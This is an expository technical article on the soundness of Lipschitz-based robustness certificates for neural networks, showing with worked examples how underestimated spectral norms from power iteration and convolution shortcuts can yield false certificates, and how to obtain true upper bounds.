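# Soundness of certified robustness for Lipschitz-constrained neural networks

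## How a Lipschitz certificate works and what soundness requires

Lipschitz-based certification is a method for proving that no small change to an input can alter the class a neural network assigns to it. The proof uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. Once this constant is known, certifying a prediction takes one comparison for each competing class.

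Lipschitz certificates address a weakness in image classifiers that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied, they could take a correctly classified image and compute a nearly identical one that the network got wrong, which they called an adversarial example. Random testing is a poor way to find these examples. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none. Better attacks have also repeatedly broken defences that were tested only against known attacks. A proof covers every change up to a stated size, including those that no attack has found.

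A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its prediction at an input x is robust at radius ε if it predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of x. Distance here is Euclidean (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of squared coordinate differences between two inputs. A certificate is a certifier's statement that a prediction is robust at a stated radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate for a wrong prediction guarantees only that the prediction stays wrong within that radius. No useful classifier is robust at every input, because some inputs lie on the decision boundary, where the two highest scores tie, so certifiers assess each input separately.

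### From weights to a certificate

In a network of n layers, layer k multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$ and adds a bias vector. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, follows every layer except the last. The derivation bounds how far apart two inputs, x and x′, can get as they pass through the network.

In a linear layer the bias cancels from the difference, so only the matrix matters. The spectral norm of a matrix, written $\|W\|$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value. Hence

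$$\|W_k x - W_k x'\| \le \|W_k\| \, \|x - x'\|.$$

ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. It acts on each coordinate separately, and for any two numbers a and b, max(0, a) and max(0, b) differ by at most |a − b|.

Stretching factors multiply when one function follows another, a rule that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove in a few lines. Write h(x) for the output of the last hidden layer. Then

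$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le \|W_1\| \, \|W_2\| \cdots \|W_{n-1}\| \, \|x - x'\|.$$

The last layer needs slightly different treatment, because the predicted class depends only on differences between scores. Let j be the winning class and i a competitor, and let $w_j$ and $w_i$ be their rows in the last weight matrix. The margin, meaning the winner's score minus the competitor's, is $(w_j - w_i) \cdot h(x)$ plus a constant from the biases. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the margin changes by at most $\|w_j - w_i\|$ times the change in h. Multiplying the two bounds gives the margin Lipschitz constant for the pair:

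$$L_{ij} = \|w_j - w_i\| \; \|W_1\| \cdots \|W_{n-1}\|.$$

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives a bound of this form for a network with one hidden layer. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives the general form.

The certificate follows at once. Moving the input by at most ε can lower the margin by at most $L_{ij}\varepsilon$. The certifier therefore checks, for every competitor i, that

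$$\text{margin}_{ij}(x) > L_{ij} \, \varepsilon.$$

If every comparison holds, class j still has the highest score at every point within ε of x. The certified radius is the smallest ratio of a margin to its constant, and it is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary.

### A network small enough to check by hand

An example network has two inputs, two classes and no biases. Its first layer is the matrix diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. A ReLU follows, then an output layer whose matrix is the identity.

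The input (1, 0.2) produces the scores 2 and 0.2, so the first class wins with a margin of 1.8. The first layer has spectral norm 2. The output rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference, (1, −1), has length √2. Multiplying this length by the spectral norm gives a margin Lipschitz constant of 2√2, about 2.83, so the certified radius is 1.8 / 2.83 = 0.636.

The true robust radius is easy to compute in this case. When both coordinates are positive, the scores are 2x₁ and x₂, and they tie along the line x₂ = 2x₁. The nearest point on that line to (1, 0.2) is (0.28, 0.56), at a distance of 1.8 / √5 ≈ 0.805. The certificate is correct, and it covers about 79% of the true radius.

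The missing fifth comes from multiplying the norms. The product is exact only if the first layer stretches most in the direction to which the margin responds most. Here the first layer stretches most along (1, 0), while the output difference points along (1, −1), so the product is larger than the smallest valid constant for this margin, √5 (about 2.24). Deep networks have more places where such mismatches can occur. The product also uses no property of ReLU except that it does not stretch distances. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product as probably the most popular bound for large networks because it is so easy to compute, but as overly conservative because it leaves out the other properties of ReLU.

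Bounding each score separately would make the certified radius even smaller. The main text of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds the Lipschitz constants of the two scores, as though a single change to the input could lower the winning score and raise the competing one by the most each constant allows. For the small network, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the radius is only 0.45. The paper's appendix proves the tighter version, which bounds the margin between the two scores directly and is the one used here.

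### Sound, complete and tight

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that is not robust, and complete if it certifies every prediction that is. Tightness measures how close the certified radius comes to the true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a certifier that rejects every input is sound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a certifier vacuous.

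Lipschitz certifiers are incomplete by design. At radius 0.7, the certifier for the small network would reject the input (1, 0.2), although the prediction is robust there. Researchers accept this limitation because complete verification is computationally hard. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that it is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently on networks of ordinary size. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify.

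Papers use conflicting terms for a wrongly certified input. Li and colleagues call it a false positive because they treat a certificate as the positive outcome, while Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call it a false negative because they treat an alarm as the positive outcome. The term "false certificate" avoids this ambiguity and means a certificate for a prediction that changes for some input within the stated radius.

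A certifier can safely overestimate the Lipschitz constant but not underestimate it. If it uses a value larger than a valid constant L, any margin that passes the stricter check would also have passed with L. Every certificate therefore remains true, though some robust predictions go uncertified. If the value is too small, margins between its threshold and the threshold for L pass the check without proof, and some of those predictions may not be robust.

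The small network is an example of both directions. Its first layer has norm 2, and its prediction at (1, 0.2) is robust up to a radius of 0.805.

| Value used for the first norm | Resulting constant | Claimed radius | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.42 | yes |
| 2 (correct) | 2.83 | 0.636 | yes |
| 1.6 | 2.26 | 0.80 | yes |
| 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.85 | no |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.27 | no |

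The input (0.2, 0.6) is a counterexample to the last row. It lies 0.89 from (1, 0.2), well inside the claimed radius, but its scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the predicted class is the second one.

In the row for 1.6, the norm is wrong by a fifth, yet the certificate is true because the slack in the product happens to cover the error. The certifier does not measure that slack. An unsound certifier can therefore run on a whole test set without a visible failure, so an attack that finds no counterexample is only weak evidence that the constant is right.

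### One computation per model, one check per input

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the product of norms is too large to certify a useful radius. Leino and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of about 54,000 for a standard classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 12 million for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With the CIFAR-10 bound, a certificate would require a margin greater than 12 million times the radius, and no realistic margin is that large for a useful radius.

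The remedy, GloRo, builds the certificate into training. It adds one more score to the network's output, ⊥, equal to the largest value of $y_i + L_{ij}\varepsilon$ over all competitors i, where $y_i$ is the competitor's score. The prediction is certified if the winning score is still the highest, and the network abstains if ⊥ is higher. This test is the margin comparison rearranged. Because ⊥ is never the correct label, ordinary training on the extended output pushes the weights towards small Lipschitz constants and sufficient margins. The upper bounds on these constants fell to 2.3 on MNIST and 15.8 on CIFAR-10.

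Certification runs in two stages. The constants $L_{ij}$ depend on the weights and not on the input, so GloRo computes them once, after training, and stores them. For each new input, it then only has to run the network as usual and make the comparison. In Leino and colleagues' timings, GloRo certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. A method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each input took 5.8 seconds, and one based on convex optimisation took about 42 minutes. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, took more than ten hours. In the later certifier by Tobler and colleagues, the second stage takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the model.

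A single global constant can be looser than a local one because it must cover the steepest part of the whole input space, while a local constant need only cover the ball around one input. However, Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of points for one classifier, another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies all of them. The theorem does not show that training will find such a classifier, and their measurements suggest that training only partly achieves this.

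Because the first stage runs only once, it can use a slow, careful method to compute the Lipschitz constant. But if the constant is too small, none of the certificates later computed from it are guaranteed to hold.

Papers usually summarize a certifier's results as verified robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified. GloRo reached a VRA of 95.7% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 58.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, about 0.141. If the certifier is sound, VRA is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, and for the CIFAR-10 model it was 69.2%. If the certifier is unsound, VRA may exceed the true share, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

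A Lipschitz constant that is too small also inflates VRA. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues searched for the steepest slope they could find and obtained 11.0, which is a lower bound on the true constant. Their upper bound was 15.8. Certifying with the lower figure would have raised VRA from 58% to 64%. They use this difference to show how much a tighter bound might gain, but an underestimate can raise VRA just as much, and the increase would look like progress in a results table.

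### Where soundness can fail

The derivation assumes exact real arithmetic and true upper bounds on the norms. A working certifier has neither by default. Software approximates the norms by iteration, and GloRo uses power iteration, which approaches the true value from below and so can underestimate the norm when it stops.

Many newer designs avoid the estimate by building every layer so that its norm is at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies this approach to models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In these designs, the certificate depends on whether each trained layer satisfies its constraint, and some constructions satisfy it only approximately.

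Correct mathematics can also meet incorrect code. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's public implementation, although its published theorem stands.

The certifier rounds when it computes the Lipschitz constants and compares the margins, but a careful implementation can prevent this from producing false certificates. The network also rounds in every layer, so the function that runs on the machine differs slightly from the function in the proof. Murray found false certificates caused by the network's rounding, even though the certifier's own arithmetic was exact.

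## Why power iteration gives estimates and not guarantees

Power iteration is the usual way to estimate a layer's spectral norm. For a weight matrix M, it starts from a vector v, normally a random one, and repeats two operations. It replaces v by $M^\top M v$, and then it divides v by its own length so that the numbers stay in range (the step that GloRo's public code got wrong). After a chosen number of repetitions it returns

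$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\|Mv\|}{\|v\|}.$$

The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio takes over all nonzero vectors, and $\hat\sigma$ is its value for one of them. So in exact arithmetic, $\hat\sigma \le \|M\|$ for any starting vector and any number of steps. Certification requires an upper bound on $\|M\|$ instead. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) lists as one of power iteration's drawbacks that its intermediate results are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

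How far the estimate falls short depends on the matrix and on the start. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, its right singular vectors, along which it stretches by the factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and σ₁ is the spectral norm. Each step multiplies the component of v along the i-th direction by σᵢ², so the component along the top direction grows fastest and v turns towards it. If the start makes an angle φ with the top direction, the tangent of that angle shrinks by a factor of at least (σ₁/σ₂)² per step. After k steps this gives

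$$\|M\| \;\ge\; \hat\sigma_k \;\ge\; \frac{\|M\|}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^{4k}\tan^2\varphi}}.$$

Multiplying $\hat\sigma_k$ by the square root in the right-hand inequality would give a true upper bound, but φ and σ₂/σ₁ are unknown. Both depend on the singular vectors and values that the program is meant to estimate.

### Two kinds of slow convergence

If the starting vector is nearly perpendicular to the top direction, tan φ is huge and the estimate can stay far too low for many steps. If it is exactly perpendicular, its component along the top direction is zero and stays zero in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors sometimes make that component nonzero, but not for a diagonal matrix, where a zero coordinate stays zero. Large angles are normal in wide layers because a random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.03 along any given direction.

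Nearly equal singular values cause a milder problem, because the vector converges slowly but the norm estimate is nearly correct from the beginning. For diag(2, 1.98), the starting vector (1, 1) lies 45 degrees from the top direction. After eight steps it is still 40 degrees away, but the estimate is 1.992, only 0.4% too low, because the matrix stretches both directions almost equally.

The first layer of the small example network, diag(2, 1), shows the effect of a bad starting vector. The layer's top direction is (1, 0). Starting from (0.001, 1), each step multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so the vector after k steps is (0.001 · 4ᵏ, 1) before normalisation. The last two columns of the table give the radius that the certifier would output for the input (1, 0.2), whose true robust radius is 0.805.

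| Steps | Estimate of the norm | Change from previous step | Claimed radius | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00002 | 0.00002 | 1.273 | no |
| 2 | 1.0004 | 0.0004 | 1.272 | no |
| 3 | 1.006 | 0.006 | 1.265 | no |
| 4 | 1.088 | 0.082 | 1.169 | no |
| 5 | 1.592 | 0.504 | 0.799 | yes |
| 6 | 1.957 | 0.365 | 0.650 | yes |
| 8 | 1.9998 | 0.003 | 0.636 | yes |

The estimate stays close to 1, the smaller singular value, for three steps. It then climbs quickly once the first coordinate is about as large as the second.

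A common stopping rule ends the iteration when two successive estimates differ by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the rule would stop this run after one step and return half the true norm. The change at step 1 is more than a hundred times smaller than the change at step 8, where the estimate has converged. A small change shows only that the estimate is moving slowly, which also happens when v is close to a singular vector other than the top one.

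The residual is a more careful test, but it has the same weakness. It measures how far $M^\top M v$ is from being a multiple of $v$, and at the start of this run it is only about 0.003. In *Computing probabilistic bounds for extreme eigenvalues of symmetric matrices*, van Dorsselaer, Hochstenbach and van der Vorst (1999) warn that small residuals in the Lanczos method do not guarantee that its estimates are close to the extreme eigenvalues. The Lanczos method is related to power iteration but is faster, and it combines the vectors from all its steps.

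### From a low estimate to a false certificate

Three steps of power iteration give the example network a margin Lipschitz constant of 1.42 and a claimed radius of about 1.27. The earlier counterexample (0.2, 0.6) refutes that radius. Five steps give a constant of 2.252, just above the smallest valid one, √5 (about 2.236). One norm estimate is still 20% too low, and the constant is valid only because the product of norms has just enough slack to offset that error.

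A small change to the output layer removes that slack: the first score becomes the first hidden value, and the second is fixed at 1. At (1, 0.2) the scores are now 2 and 1, and the product of norms gives the exact constant, 2, and the exact radius, 0.5. The five-step estimate of the same matrix was harmless in the earlier network, but here the certifier would use it to claim a radius of 0.628. The input (0.45, 0.2) is only 0.55 away and has scores 0.9 and 1, so the predicted class changes within the claimed radius and the certificate is false.

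Errors also compound with depth. If the norm estimate for each of n layers is too low by a fraction δ, the product of the estimates is $(1-\delta)^n$ times the product of the true norms, and the claimed radius is too large by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)^n$.

| Shortfall per layer | Layers | Estimated product / true product | Claimed radius grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.61 | 65% |
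| 1% | 100 | 0.37 | 173% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.60 | 67% |

Even in the mild case, if the spectral norm of each of fifty layers like diag(2, 1.98) were underestimated by 0.4%, the product of the estimates would be about 81% of the true product.

Some networks use the estimate inside the layer. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its estimated norm, which is meant to give the result norm 1. If the estimate falls short by a fraction δ of the true norm, the result instead has norm 1/(1 − δ), which exceeds 1. Dividing diag(2, 1) by its three-step estimate leaves a layer of norm 1.99. A certifier that assumes a norm of 1 for every such layer makes the same compounded error as one that multiplies low estimates. Brau and colleagues list spectral normalisation among the constructions that are 1-Lipschitz (have Lipschitz constant at most 1) for every choice of parameters. This is correct when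 the divisor is the exact norm but can fail when it is an estimate from a truncated iteration.

### Why training uses it anyway

Power iteration takes little computation. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) explains that computing the spectral norm of an n × n matrix directly takes on the order of n³ operations, while one power step takes on the order of n². The program does not need to construct the full matrix, which would be enormous for a convolutional layer, because it can multiply by $M^\top M$ with one forward pass through the layer followed by one backward pass. The result is also differentiable with respect to the weights, so gradient descent can lower the norm during training.

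Warm starting reduces the computation further. The weights change little between training steps, so the program can start from the previous step's vector and improve it with a few more iterations. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives this reason for using few iterations. Five is a common choice. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* cites experiments in which five were accurate enough, but notes that the result is still an underestimate and so gives no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

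A saved vector can also get stuck. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) reports this for batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each coordinate separately. The vector converged to a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and then stayed the same however much the other parameters changed. With diag(2, 1), the stuck vector would be (1, 0). If training later changed the matrix to diag(2, 3), the estimate would remain 2 while the norm was 3. This is the same failure as with a perpendicular starting vector, but here training causes it. The paper's remedy is to add a small perturbation to the vector at every iteration.

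Using these estimates in training does not make a certificate unsound, so long as the certifier does not reuse them. For GloRo, Leino and colleagues acknowledge that their warm-started estimate "may not guarantee an upper bound", but consider this inconsequential if a true upper bound, computed after training, can still certify the model.

### What certifiers do after training

Leino and colleagues say that the power method "must be run to convergence" for that final computation. But its estimates approach the norm from below and reach it only in the limit, and a program can judge convergence only by a stopping rule of the kind that fails in the example above. More iterations reduce the likely error but do not make the estimate an upper bound.

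On ordinarily trained models, the remaining error seems to be small. Tobler and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with GloRo's method and certified it with proven upper bounds on the norms. They certified 95.74% of the 10,000 test images, two images fewer than the 95.76% certified by GloRo's own code. This result is little evidence about a model supplied by someone who wants the estimate to fail and knows the start vector, since that person can choose weights whose top direction is perpendicular to the start vector.

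Later designs vary in how long they iterate. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduces a layer that maps x to

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\, W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

which never increases distances if the norm is exact. The paper computes the norm once per layer for inference and treats 100 iterations as enough to converge. This layer is unusually sensitive to a shortfall, because the norm enters squared and with a factor of 2. If the estimate is 1% too low, the layer can stretch distances by up to $2/0.99^2 - 1 \approx 1.04$, so a 1% error in the norm becomes a 4% error in the layer's Lipschitz constant.

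A more recent paper, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026), bases a certificate on far fewer steps. It proposes HyCAS, an image classifier that injects random noise inside its layers. HyCAS computes the norm of a convolution exactly, through a Fourier transform, when that is practical, and otherwise uses five steps of power iteration. Each block also contains a branch of random filters, for which HyCAS runs only two steps, separately for each image in a batch, and averages the results. Because each result underestimates the norm, the average does too, and the largest result would have been closer.

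The paper then treats all these layers as having norm at most 1, derives a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 for the whole network, and certifies a radius of a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores. The supporting lemma states that dividing a kernel by max($\hat\sigma$, 1) gives a kernel with norm at most 1. For a kernel with norm above 1, this requires $\hat\sigma$ to be at least the true norm, but power iteration guarantees that $\hat\sigma$ is at most the true norm. The implementation adds 10⁻⁶ to the divisor, which covers an underestimate of about one part in a million.

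The margin certificate in HyCAS depends on truncated power iteration, and its proof has a gap wherever the network uses that method. A particular certificate could still be correct, because slack elsewhere in the bound may cover the error. HyCAS also computes a radius by randomized smoothing, which does not use the Lipschitz constant. Its certification algorithm returns the larger of the two radii, so the result depends on the norm estimates whenever the margin radius is larger.

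### Upper bounds that hold with a stated probability

Starting power iteration from a random vector lets us bound the probability that its estimate falls far below the true value. The idea goes back to Dixon (1983). Kuczyński and Woźniakowski (1992) analysed both power iteration and the Lanczos method with a random start. One such bound has a short proof.

Draw a vector x whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and let u be the top singular direction of M, with length 1. After k steps without normalisation, the component of the vector along u is $\|M\|^{2k}(u \cdot x)$. The whole vector is at least as long as this component:

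$$\|(M^\top M)^k x\| \;\ge\; \|M\|^{2k}\,|u \cdot x|.$$

Nobody knows u, but u · x is itself a standard normal number whatever u is. The probability that it lies between −1/θ and 1/θ is less than 0.8/θ, for any positive number θ. Outside that range, |u · x| is at least 1/θ. Rearranging gives

$$\Pr\!\left[\;\|M\| \le \left(\theta\,\|(M^\top M)^k x\|\right)^{1/(2k)}\;\right] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{0.8}{\theta}.$$

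The program already has everything the formula needs. If it normalises at each step, it can recover the length on the left by multiplying the lengths it divided out.

With θ = 1,000, the bound fails with probability below 0.08%. The start (0.001, 1) from the worked example is exactly at the limit of what this θ covers. After three steps, when plain power iteration returned 1.006, the inflated bound is 3.16. After eight steps it is 2.00001, just above the true norm of 2. This θ does not cover a start of (0.0005, 1), for which the eight-step bound would have been about 1.92, which is too low.

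A safe bound is only slightly loose if the iteration runs long enough, because the formula takes the 2k-th root of θ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and θ = 1,000, a typical start gives a bound at most 2.8 times the true norm after five steps, and at most 5% above it after 100 steps or 0.5% after 1,000. Five steps are therefore too few for a useful bound of this kind, but 1,000 are practical because the computation happens only once per model.

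Other methods get tighter bounds from the same amount of work. *Probabilistic upper bounds for the matrix two-norm* (Hochstenbach, 2013) uses polynomials from a Lanczos-type process. It pairs an upper bound that holds with a user-chosen probability with a lower bound that always holds, so the user can see how much uncertainty remains. For large matrices, this can give a narrow interval within a fraction of a second. *On the upper bounds for the matrix spectral norm* (Naumov, Rakhuba et al., 2025) proposes another estimator that uses only matrix–vector products, and reports much tighter upper bounds than the power method gives, especially for matrices whose singular values fall off quickly.

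The randomness in a certificate built on such a bound comes from the start vectors, which are drawn once per model. For a network with ten estimated layers and θ = 8,000, all ten bounds hold with probability at least 99.9%, and in that case every certificate for the model is sound, up to rounding. If any bound fails, the guarantee may fail for all the certificates together. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, has a separate chance of error on each input. Leino and colleagues note that its usual error rate is about 0.1%, so some false certificates are to be expected in a test set of several thousand images.

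The stated probability also holds only if the program draws the random vector independently of the weights, which rules out a vector saved from training or a fixed seed known to whoever supplied the model. Running the estimator several times and keeping the largest bound is safe, but keeping the smallest raises the failure probability, because a single unlucky draw can then make the result too small. To remove the failure probability, a certifier needs a method that approaches the norm from above, such as Gram iteration.

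## Convolutions and built-in constraints: where other approximations enter

An accurate spectral norm supports a certificate only if it is the norm of the map the layer computes. In a fully connected layer, that map is the weight matrix. A convolutional layer stores a small kernel of weights and applies it at every position of an image. The matrix for the whole layer is far larger than the kernel, so programs often compute the norm of something smaller.

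### The kernel's norm is not the layer's norm

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known shortcut in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. For a kernel with $d_{in}$ input channels, $d_{out}$ output channels and a window of h × w pixels, they arrange the weights in a matrix R with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in} h w$ columns. They then estimate the norm of R by power iteration and divide the kernel by the estimate.

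R maps one patch of the image to the output at one position. Its norm does not account for the overlap between patches, which lets a single input pixel contribute to as many as hw outputs. For a one-channel 3 × 3 kernel of nine ones, R is a single row of nine ones, so its norm is 3. But on a constant image, every output away from the border is nine times the input. The norm of the layer is 8.95 on a 32 × 32 image with zero padding, and exactly 9 if the image wraps around. Dividing the kernel by 3 therefore leaves a layer that can stretch distances almost threefold, and ten such layers could stretch them by a factor of nearly 3¹⁰, about 59,000.

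Counting the overlaps gives a valid correction. The output at each position is at most ‖R‖ times as long as its patch. Each pixel lies in at most hw patches, so the squared lengths of all patches add up to at most hw times the squared length of the image. Hence

$$\|\text{layer}\| \le \sqrt{hw}\;\|R\|.$$

For a 3 × 3 kernel the factor is 3, and the kernel of ones shows that no smaller factor is safe for every kernel. The bound covers zero padding and wrap-around padding at any stride, but not padding that copies or reflects pixels at the border, because the copies add more overlaps.

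Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that stride and padding affect the norm, but say that the result differs only by "some predefined K". The factor √(hw) does bound the ratio in advance, but the ratio itself depends on the weights. For example, it is 1 for a kernel with a single nonzero entry. Their aim was to stabilise the training of image generators, and no certificate depended on the norm. *Fantastic Four* (2019) cites observations that such shortcuts underestimate the norm, and gives a guaranteed upper bound that was within 1.5 times the exact value in every layer compared except the first.

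Brau and colleagues describe spectral normalisation as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself, but the original paper uses the norm of the reshaped kernel. Anyone who reuses a spectral-normalisation layer in a certifier needs to check which norm the code divides by.

### Exact norms for images that wrap around

For a layer with circular padding, where the right edge of the image continues at the left and the bottom at the top, Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, derived the exact norm. Such a layer does not mix waves of different frequencies. In one dimension with one channel, it multiplies a wave of frequency ω by

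$$\hat K(\omega) = \sum_j K_j e^{ij\omega},$$

where $K_j$ is the weight for the neighbour j places away. Only n frequencies fit on a circle of n pixels, namely the multiples of 2π/n, and the layer's norm is the largest value of $|\hat K|$ among them.

With m input and m output channels on an n × n image, each of the n² frequencies has its own m × m matrix instead of a single multiplier. The layer's singular values are the singular values of all these matrices together. Computing them takes two lines of NumPy and time proportional to n²m²(m + log n), whereas decomposing the layer's full matrix would take time proportional to n⁶m³.

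Most practical layers pad with zeros instead of wrapping around. Sedghi and colleagues treat wrapping around as an approximation to zero padding, and *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) studies the same approximation for large images. But a certificate needs an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant, and this approximation can overestimate or underestimate it.

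For example, the kernel (−1, 0, 1) subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. Its multiplier has size 2|sin ω|, which peaks at 2 when ω is a quarter turn. Whether that frequency is among the n available ones depends on the signal's length.

| Signal length | Norm with circular padding | Norm with zero padding | Does the circular value bound the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.732 | 1.414 | yes |
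| 6 | 1.732 | 1.802 | no |
| 8 | 2.000 | 1.879 | yes |
| 10 | 1.902 | 1.919 | no |
| 30 | 1.9890 | 1.9897 | no |

The shortfall is small and shrinks as the signal gets longer, but it compounds over layers like any other underestimate. The error is larger if a program computes the norm at one image size and runs the network at another. For example, the circular value for length 6 is 13% below the one for length 8.

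The exact circular norm gives an upper bound for a zero-padded layer if it is computed on a slightly larger grid. When a 3 × 3 kernel acts on an n × n image with one pixel of zero padding, the same result comes from placing the image on a wrapped (n + 1) × (n + 1) grid, filling the extra row and column with zeros, convolving, and cropping. Adding zeros does not change distances and cropping cannot increase them, so the zero-padded layer's norm is at most the circular norm at size n + 1. For the signal of length 6, this bound is 1.950, which is above the zero-padded norm of 1.802.

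Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, use Gram iteration to obtain upper bounds for both kinds of padding. For circular padding, they apply it to the matrix at each frequency. For zero padding, they rely on the fact that a convolution followed by its transpose is again a convolution, provided the padding is wide enough to keep every overlap. They convolve the kernel with itself and repeat this on the result, for t steps in all. They then add up the absolute values of the final kernel's entries for each channel and take the 2ᵗ-th root of the largest sum. With the kernel (−1, 0, 1), one step gives (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1), whose absolute values add up to 4. The square root is 2, a valid bound for every length in the table. For circular padding, the bounds converge to the true norm from above. For zero padding, the method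 never uses the image size, so its result can stay slightly above the norm at a particular size.

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) also gives a bound that does not depend on image size. It uses the tensor norm of the kernel, treated as a four-dimensional array. This norm is the largest value the array can produce when multiplied by one unit vector along each dimension. The layer's spectral norm is at most the tensor norm times a constant factor. If the unit vectors may be complex, the factor √(hw) is enough, because the Fourier transform at any frequency multiplies the kernel by one vector of length √h and another of length √w. But the tensor norm is itself a maximum over vectors, so a program that stops searching for it early can return too small a value, just as power iteration can.

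### Layers built to have norm at most 1

Most layers of this kind aim for orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W = I$ and so preserve all distances. If a matrix only comes close, its norm still obeys

$$\|W\| \le \sqrt{1 + \|W^\top W - I\|}.$$

A certifier can bound the right-hand side after training and use that bound instead of assuming 1, whatever method trained the layer. This matters more for some constructions than others, because they leave different errors when the computation stops.

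AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, uses a closed formula. From an unrestricted matrix θ it computes

$$W = \theta D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j \left|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\right|,$$

where D is diagonal. The formula rescales each column of θ according to its own length and its overlap with the other columns, and this is enough to guarantee ‖W‖ ≤ 1. For convolutions, the sum also runs over spatial offsets. Nothing iterates, so only rounding error remains.

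In their review of earlier layers, Hu and colleagues print the AOL formula with the exponent −1 instead of −1/2. For the 1 × 1 matrix θ = 0.5, the correct formula gives W = 1, but the printed one gives W = 2, which doubles every distance. Their own network does not use AOL, so the error does not affect their results, but a program that used the printed formula would be unsound.

The Cayley transform needs a matrix inverse. It first forms the skew-symmetric matrix $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, meaning that $A^\top = -A$, and then computes

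$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

For a skew-symmetric matrix A, the Cayley transform $W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$ always exists and is exactly orthogonal. If a numerical solver leaves a residual $E = W(I + A) - (I - A)$, then ‖W‖ is at most 1 + ‖E‖, because $(I + A)^{-1}$ never stretches a vector. A direct solver leaves a residual near the rounding level, while an iterative solver that stops early can leave more. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) extends the method to convolutions by applying it at each frequency. This relies on circular convolution, so the layer must use circular convolution when it runs. The bound still holds if the image is zero-padded first and the output is cropped afterwards.

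Björck orthogonalisation improves a matrix step by step:

$$W_{k+1} = W_k\left(I + \tfrac12(I - W_k^\top W_k)\right).$$

Each step changes a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values are 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999, approaching 1 from below, so stopping early gives a layer that shrinks some distances but never stretches any. In exact arithmetic, the layer never stretches distances after the first step if the starting matrix has norm at most 2. If the norm is above √5, about 2.24, the largest singular value grows instead of converging. Implementations therefore rescale the matrix first, usually to a norm of at most 1. Even a rough norm estimate is safe for this if it is at least half the true value.

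Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the matrix exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution A,

$$\exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^3}{6} + \cdots,$$

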